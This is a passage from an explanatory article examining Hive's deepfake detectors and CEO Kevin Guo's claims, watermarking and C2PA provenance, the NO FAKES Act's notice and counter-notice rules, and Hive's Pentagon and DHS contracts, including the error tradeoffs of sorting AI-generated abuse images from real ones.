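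His company is sceptical of such records. In its January 2026 post, Hive argues that cropping removes visible watermarks, that heavy editing can destroy invisible ones, and that only the company that embedded an invisible watermark can reliably read it. It adds that messaging apps and file conversions often strip provenance data by accident. Hive accepts watermarks as "an additional layer" and recommends detectors, which it sells. Most of the criticisms are fair. Hive also says its own method still works on edited content, but the Chicago team found that even ordinary alterations lowered Hive's detection rate somewhat.

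| Method | Who must cooperate | If the mark is missing or removed | If generated media become indistinguishable from real media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nobody who made or shared the file | There is no mark to remove, but alterations can hide the traces | Fails on single items |
| Watermark | The generator's maker | The file may be real, or may come from an unmarked generator | Still works on marked files |
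| Signed provenance | Makers of cameras, generators and editing software, and the sites that carry the file | The file's origin is unknown | Still works on signed files, real or generated |

The last column matters most for Guo's forecast. A watermark avoids the formal limit on detection because it deliberately makes a generator's output different from human work. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance (TV) for a watermarked model can be high, so the ceiling on detection can be close to 1. But they add that every major generator would have to use a watermark, since a forger will otherwise choose one that doesn't. They also found that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. And they learned a watermark's pattern and wrote text that carried it, so a mark can appear on something the model never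 produced.

Signed provenance attaches a record of how a file was made, so it does not depend on any difference between real and generated content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies present it to users as Content Credentials. A camera or program computes a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs it together with the record. Other software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has changed the file without updating the record, the new hash will not match the signed one.

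Adoption grew in 2025. In January the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) reported that the specification was on a fast track to become an international standard, ISO 22144. In September Google said its Pixel 10 phones would support it, according to Fortune (2025), which also lists Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta among the backers. TikTok had already said it would use Content Credentials to label realistic AI-generated content from its own tools. But support from a phone or a generator doesn't ensure that the record reaches viewers. In January 2026 Hive was still warning that social platforms could strip the record when people shared a file.

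If Guo is right that detection will eventually become nearly impossible, detection companies can't keep supplying the label he asked for in 2023. The makers of cameras and generators would have to supply it, and labels on real media would be the most useful, since forgers have no reason to label their fakes. Even a valid signature proves only where a file came from. If someone used a camera that signs its files to record a screen showing a fake video, the recording would still carry a valid signature.

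## The dangers Guo names, the laws he supports and the agencies that buy from Hive

A detector's value depends partly on the harm undetected fakes do. Guo has warned about damage to financial markets, intelligence agencies, insurers and national defence. He has also warned that a few large companies could end up controlling AI.

### Markets, intelligence and insurance

Guo told Semafor that a single piece of AI-generated content can cause a market crash. His example was a picture posted in May 2023 that seemed to show an explosion at the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at most and recovered within minutes. Local fire officials soon confirmed there had been no explosion.

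A fake report with no picture had moved the market further ten years earlier. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 briefly fell by nearly 1%. People believed the report because it came from the AP's account, and a detector would have had nothing to examine. The Pentagon picture caused a brief dip rather than a crash, though a fake that takes hours to disprove might do lasting damage, especially to a single company's shares.

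Guo also called deepfakes a serious concern for every intelligence agency, because agencies have to trust the "authenticity and diversity" of their data. He presumably meant that an analyst might accept a fake as evidence, or mistake many fakes from one source for independent witnesses. Semafor's account gives no example of a fooled agency. DefenseScoop (2024) illustrated a report on the Pentagon's search for detectors with a deepfake of President Zelensky. In it, he seems to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their weapons. The video was crude, Zelensky quickly answered it with a real one, and it was aimed at soldiers and the public, not analysts.

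In the York interview on Dailymotion, Guo said people were sending insurers photographs of car bumpers with AI-generated scratches. He said the insurers noticed because claims for bumper damage had risen "by 100x or something" in August. He named no insurer and gave no source. An insurer that normally handles 1,000 bumper claims a month would have received 100,000, which is hard to believe unless the figure applies to a very small category of claims. Even a real increase of that size would not show how many of the photographs were fake. The fraud is plausible, since a scratch is easy to generate and insurers may not examine small claims closely.

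In December 2024 Guo told *MIT Technology Review* that defending against deepfakes is "existential". He was talking about the Pentagon contract, and he went on to describe deepfakes as a development in cyberwarfare. He meant that a country's security could depend on recognising an enemy's fakes. In writing about AI risk, "existential" usually refers to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but nothing in Guo's remark suggests that he thinks deepfakes, or AI in general, could wipe out humanity.

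### Control of the AI industry

When York asked about the biggest risk in the AI industry, Guo said his "single biggest concern" was that all innovation would end up with the existing giants, and he named Google, Amazon and Microsoft. He did not mention deepfakes in his answer. He found it odd that so many AI start-ups were taking large sums from these companies or were even under their control. He said independent start-ups had at least had a chance in earlier shifts in technology.

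He had good evidence for what he said about the money. By the end of 2023 Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had each committed billions to Anthropic. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these deals.

But Guo was also describing his competitors. He told York that he wanted people to talk about Hive the way they talk about Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and he presented its independence as a reason to buy. He said a company like Snap would not be comfortable sending all its content to a firm that Facebook owned. That is a reasonable worry for a customer, but it doesn't prove his broader claim that concentration is bad for the world. At the end of the interview he advised young founders to build on other companies' models, and gave OpenAI and Hive as examples.

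### The laws he praises

Guo told Semafor that deepfakes are "one of the cases where more regulation is certainly needed and helpful". He praised laws in the UK and Europe and pointed to Singapore, which had just banned all political deepfakes, according to Semafor's paraphrase.

Singapore's law is much narrower than that. Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act on 15 October 2024, nine days before the interview. It applies only to online election advertising, from the issue of the writ that starts an election until the polls close. It bans digitally generated or altered content that shows a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not, if the content is realistic enough for some members of the public to believe. It doesn't cover a deepfake of a minister posted between elections, or an obvious cartoon. The law is broader than Semafor's description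 in one respect, because it also covers misleading edits made without AI. The word "all" may be Semafor's and not Guo's.

Semafor does not say which British and European laws he had in mind. Two likely candidates are the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, and the EU's AI Act of 2024. The AI Act requires companies that make generators to mark their output in machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It relies more on watermarks and provenance than on the detectors Hive sells.

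Guo added that existing legislation was not "hard coded" for how pervasive fake content would become. He seems to have meant that lawmakers were treating fakes as occasional. If he is right that most online content will soon be AI-generated, a law that depends on someone reporting each fake will be difficult to enforce.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, the one bill Guo has formally endorsed, depends on that kind of reporting. It would give every American a federal property right in their own voice and likeness. The bill covers "digital replicas", which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. Anyone who distributed one without the person's consent could be liable, as could a platform that hosted one knowing that the person had not agreed to it.

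In the April 2025 post endorsing the bill, Hive said its detectors could help companies comply. Its music detector could find imitations such as "Heart on My Sleeve", a viral song with AI-generated copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and its celebrity recognition model could find copied faces. The law would therefore probably bring Hive business. But liability depends on whether the singer or actor gave permission, which these tools can't determine.

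*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, shows that YouTube, TikTok, OpenAI, IBM, Disney and the main record companies also endorse the version introduced on 20 May 2026. In a new statement, Guo called the bill "a balanced step" and said it now fitted the way platforms operate.

Free-speech groups disagreed about the balance. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, joined several law professors and other scholars in sending Congress a letter about an earlier version of the bill. They objected that a platform would have to remove material after a single report, with no adequate procedure for restoring it even if the platform later concluded that it was not a deepfake. The person who posted it would have to go to court, which few people can afford. Someone who disliked a critical but lawful video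 could therefore have it removed at almost no risk.

The 2026 revision answers part of this with a counter-notice, a formal way to contest a removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill, explains the steps:

1. The person who posted the material signs a statement in front of a notary. It must explain, under penalty of perjury, why the material is not a replica, is an authorised one, or falls under one of the bill's exclusions.
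2. The person also gives an address, telephone number and email address, and accepts the jurisdiction of the federal courts.
3. If the platform chooses to restore the material, it sends the counter-notice to whoever complained.
4. The platform waits at least 14 days and then puts the material back, unless the other side has sued.

Someone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a counter-notice owes $25,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The revision also exempts non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions when they act without a commercial purpose.

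This is an improvement, but it will do little for someone who posts satire anonymously. That person would have to find a notary, give personal details to the target of the joke, and wait two weeks for the platform to restore the post, which it doesn't have to do. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation after the revision, still described the bill in *Tell Congress* as "another layer of internet censorship".

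Detection errors could make such disputes worse. A politician might report a genuine, embarrassing recording as a fake, and an unsure platform might run it through a detector. If the detector gave it a high score, as Hive's did with the real video of Netanyahu in the café, the platform would have a reason to take down authentic footage. Under the bill, the person who posted it would then face the notary and the 14-day wait.

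The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* adds that a few senators had First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before the full Senate votes.

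They had not done so by 30 September, when Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he was worried about satire from sites such as The Onion and about the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, replied that Congress had no AI bill that was more "baked, ready-to-go". The bill can still pass by an ordinary vote. If it hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

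### The Pentagon contract

Hive already had its first large government customer for deepfake detection when it endorsed the bill. The Defense Innovation Unit announced on 5 December 2024 that it would pay Hive $2.4 million over two years for a prototype. DefenseScoop had reported in June that the unit wanted to adopt commercial detection tools quickly. Biometric Update reports that the unit chose Hive from among 36 firms.

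MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes the announcement at length. DIU said the department needed detection that could "keep pace with" the tools people use to make fakes. Captain Anthony Bustamante, the project manager, said the prototype could help detect AI deception "at scale". MeriTalk and Smith (2024), in *DOD Selects Hive to Prototype Deepfake Detection, Attribution Tech*, both described Hive as a smart-home company based in London, confusing it with a British brand of thermostats and other household devices.

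Hive (2024) says the contract is meant to support the intelligence community and lists five models it has supplied. One looks for AI-generated images and video, another for AI-generated audio, and two more for swapped faces in images and in video. The fifth, a "liveness" model, checks whether a face is part of the scene or appears on a screen or in a picture within it. That could help catch a fake video that has been filmed off a screen.

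All five run offline on the department's own machines. Guo told *MIT Technology Review* that this keeps sensitive information from leaking, but it also means someone has to install each of the detector's regular updates by hand.

His other reasons, in Hive's press release, are more promotional. He promised "unmatched detection accuracy and speed" and tools that "stay ahead of potential threats". Four months later, when he supported the NO FAKES Act, he said more modestly that detection and generation must evolve in parallel.

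Ben Zhao, one of the researchers behind the Chicago study, objected that off-the-shelf products are not enough against sophisticated states. He told *MIT Technology Review* that their makers can do very little to make them completely robust to an unforeseen attack by a nation state. A foreign intelligence service has the staff and money to study a detector for months. If the Pentagon's copies share the weaknesses of Hive's public versions, the service can test its fakes on those versions without breaking into the Pentagon.

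Complete robustness is a very high standard, and a detector that catches only careless fakes can still save analysts time. Zhao's objection is much stronger against an analyst who treats a low score as proof that a video is real. The department was also not relying on Hive alone. According to MeriTalk, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding separate work on manipulated media.

The two-year contract ends in December 2026. Neither DIU nor Hive appears to have published test results or announced a renewal or follow-on contract. That is weak evidence about how well the detector works, because an intelligence agency has good reason to keep error rates secret. DIU's prototype agreements also usually allow a successful supplier to move to a larger production contract without another competition.

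### Sorting images of child abuse

In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had given Hive a $150,000 contract for a three-month trial. The department's Cyber Crimes Center, which investigates child exploitation across borders, wanted to distinguish AI-generated sexual abuse images from photographs of real victims.

Melissa Stroebel of Thorn, a child-safety non-profit that works with Hive, told Fortune (2026) that knowing whether an image is AI-generated or shows a child currently in danger is critical for deciding which cases to take first. She added that authorities treat both kinds of report the same way. ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reports that officials fear investigators will waste time searching for children who don't exist.

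The department awarded the contract without competitive bidding. Parts of its written justification are redacted, but the rest relies mainly on the Chicago study, in which Hive beat four other detectors on art, and on the Pentagon contract. Hive's own slides cite both. The Pentagon contract is some evidence of quality, since DIU had 36 firms to choose from. But it was for building and testing a prototype for use against disinformation, and winning it is no evidence of how well Hive sorts images of abuse.

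The Chicago study is not much closer to the task. It included only 40 human-made photographs, all by artists. Even if Hive judged every one correctly, its true false positive rate on such photographs could still be about 7%, at 95% confidence:

0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

Abuse images are often phone photos that people have compressed, cropped or copied from a screen, so an error rate measured on artists' photographs may not apply to them.

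The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. If the detector labels an AI-generated image real, investigators may spend days looking for a child who does not exist. If it labels a real photograph AI-generated, they may set aside the case of a child who is still being abused.

Suppose the centre receives 10,000 new images, of which 2,000 are AI-generated, and uses a detector with a detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 1%. (These figures are again hypothetical.) The detector correctly removes 1,940 AI-generated images from the queue, which saves a lot of work, but it also mistakenly removes 80 photographs of real children.

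The centre can reduce that number with a stricter threshold, and a simple calculation shows how strict it should be. Let *c* be the number of wasted searches that would be as bad as one overlooked victim, and *q* the probability that an image is AI-generated. Putting the image aside has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*, and keeping it in the queue has an expected cost of *q*. Investigators should put it aside only if

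*q* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If overlooking one victim is as bad as 100 wasted searches, *q* must be above 99%. Hive's raw score can't safely be used as *q*, as its 96.9% score for the Netanyahu video showed.

Guo replied in *MIT Technology Review* that the detector was not trained specifically on abuse images and doesn't need to be, because it looks for patterns in the pixels that generalise to other subjects. He is probably right about the detection rate. People who make such images often use open models that they can run and modify on their own computers, and Hive reliably caught images from models of this kind in the Chicago study. The more dangerous error is mistaking a real photograph for a generated one, and that risk depends on whether a phone's processing or heavy compression can leave marks that look like a generator's.

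He also said that Hive benchmarks its detectors for each customer's use. A benchmark on this material would be far better evidence than the art study, but Guo gave no results and said he could not discuss the contract's details. Hive couldn't just collect its own test set, since US law makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, to possess such images. Either the department would have to run the test on files it already holds, or Hive would have to use lawful substitutes, which might not be similar enough.

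Even a correct result can mislead an investigator. ABC News reported that a soldier in Alaska was accused of using an AI chatbot to turn innocent pictures of children he knew into sexually explicit ones. A good detector would label those images AI-generated, but the children are real and may be within the suspect's reach, so investigators still have to identify them.

The trial should have ended around the end of 2025. Three months was long enough to run the detector on closed cases, in which investigators already know which images are real, and count how often it mislabeled real images and fake ones. Neither Hive nor the department appears to have published such a count or said whether the contract continued.
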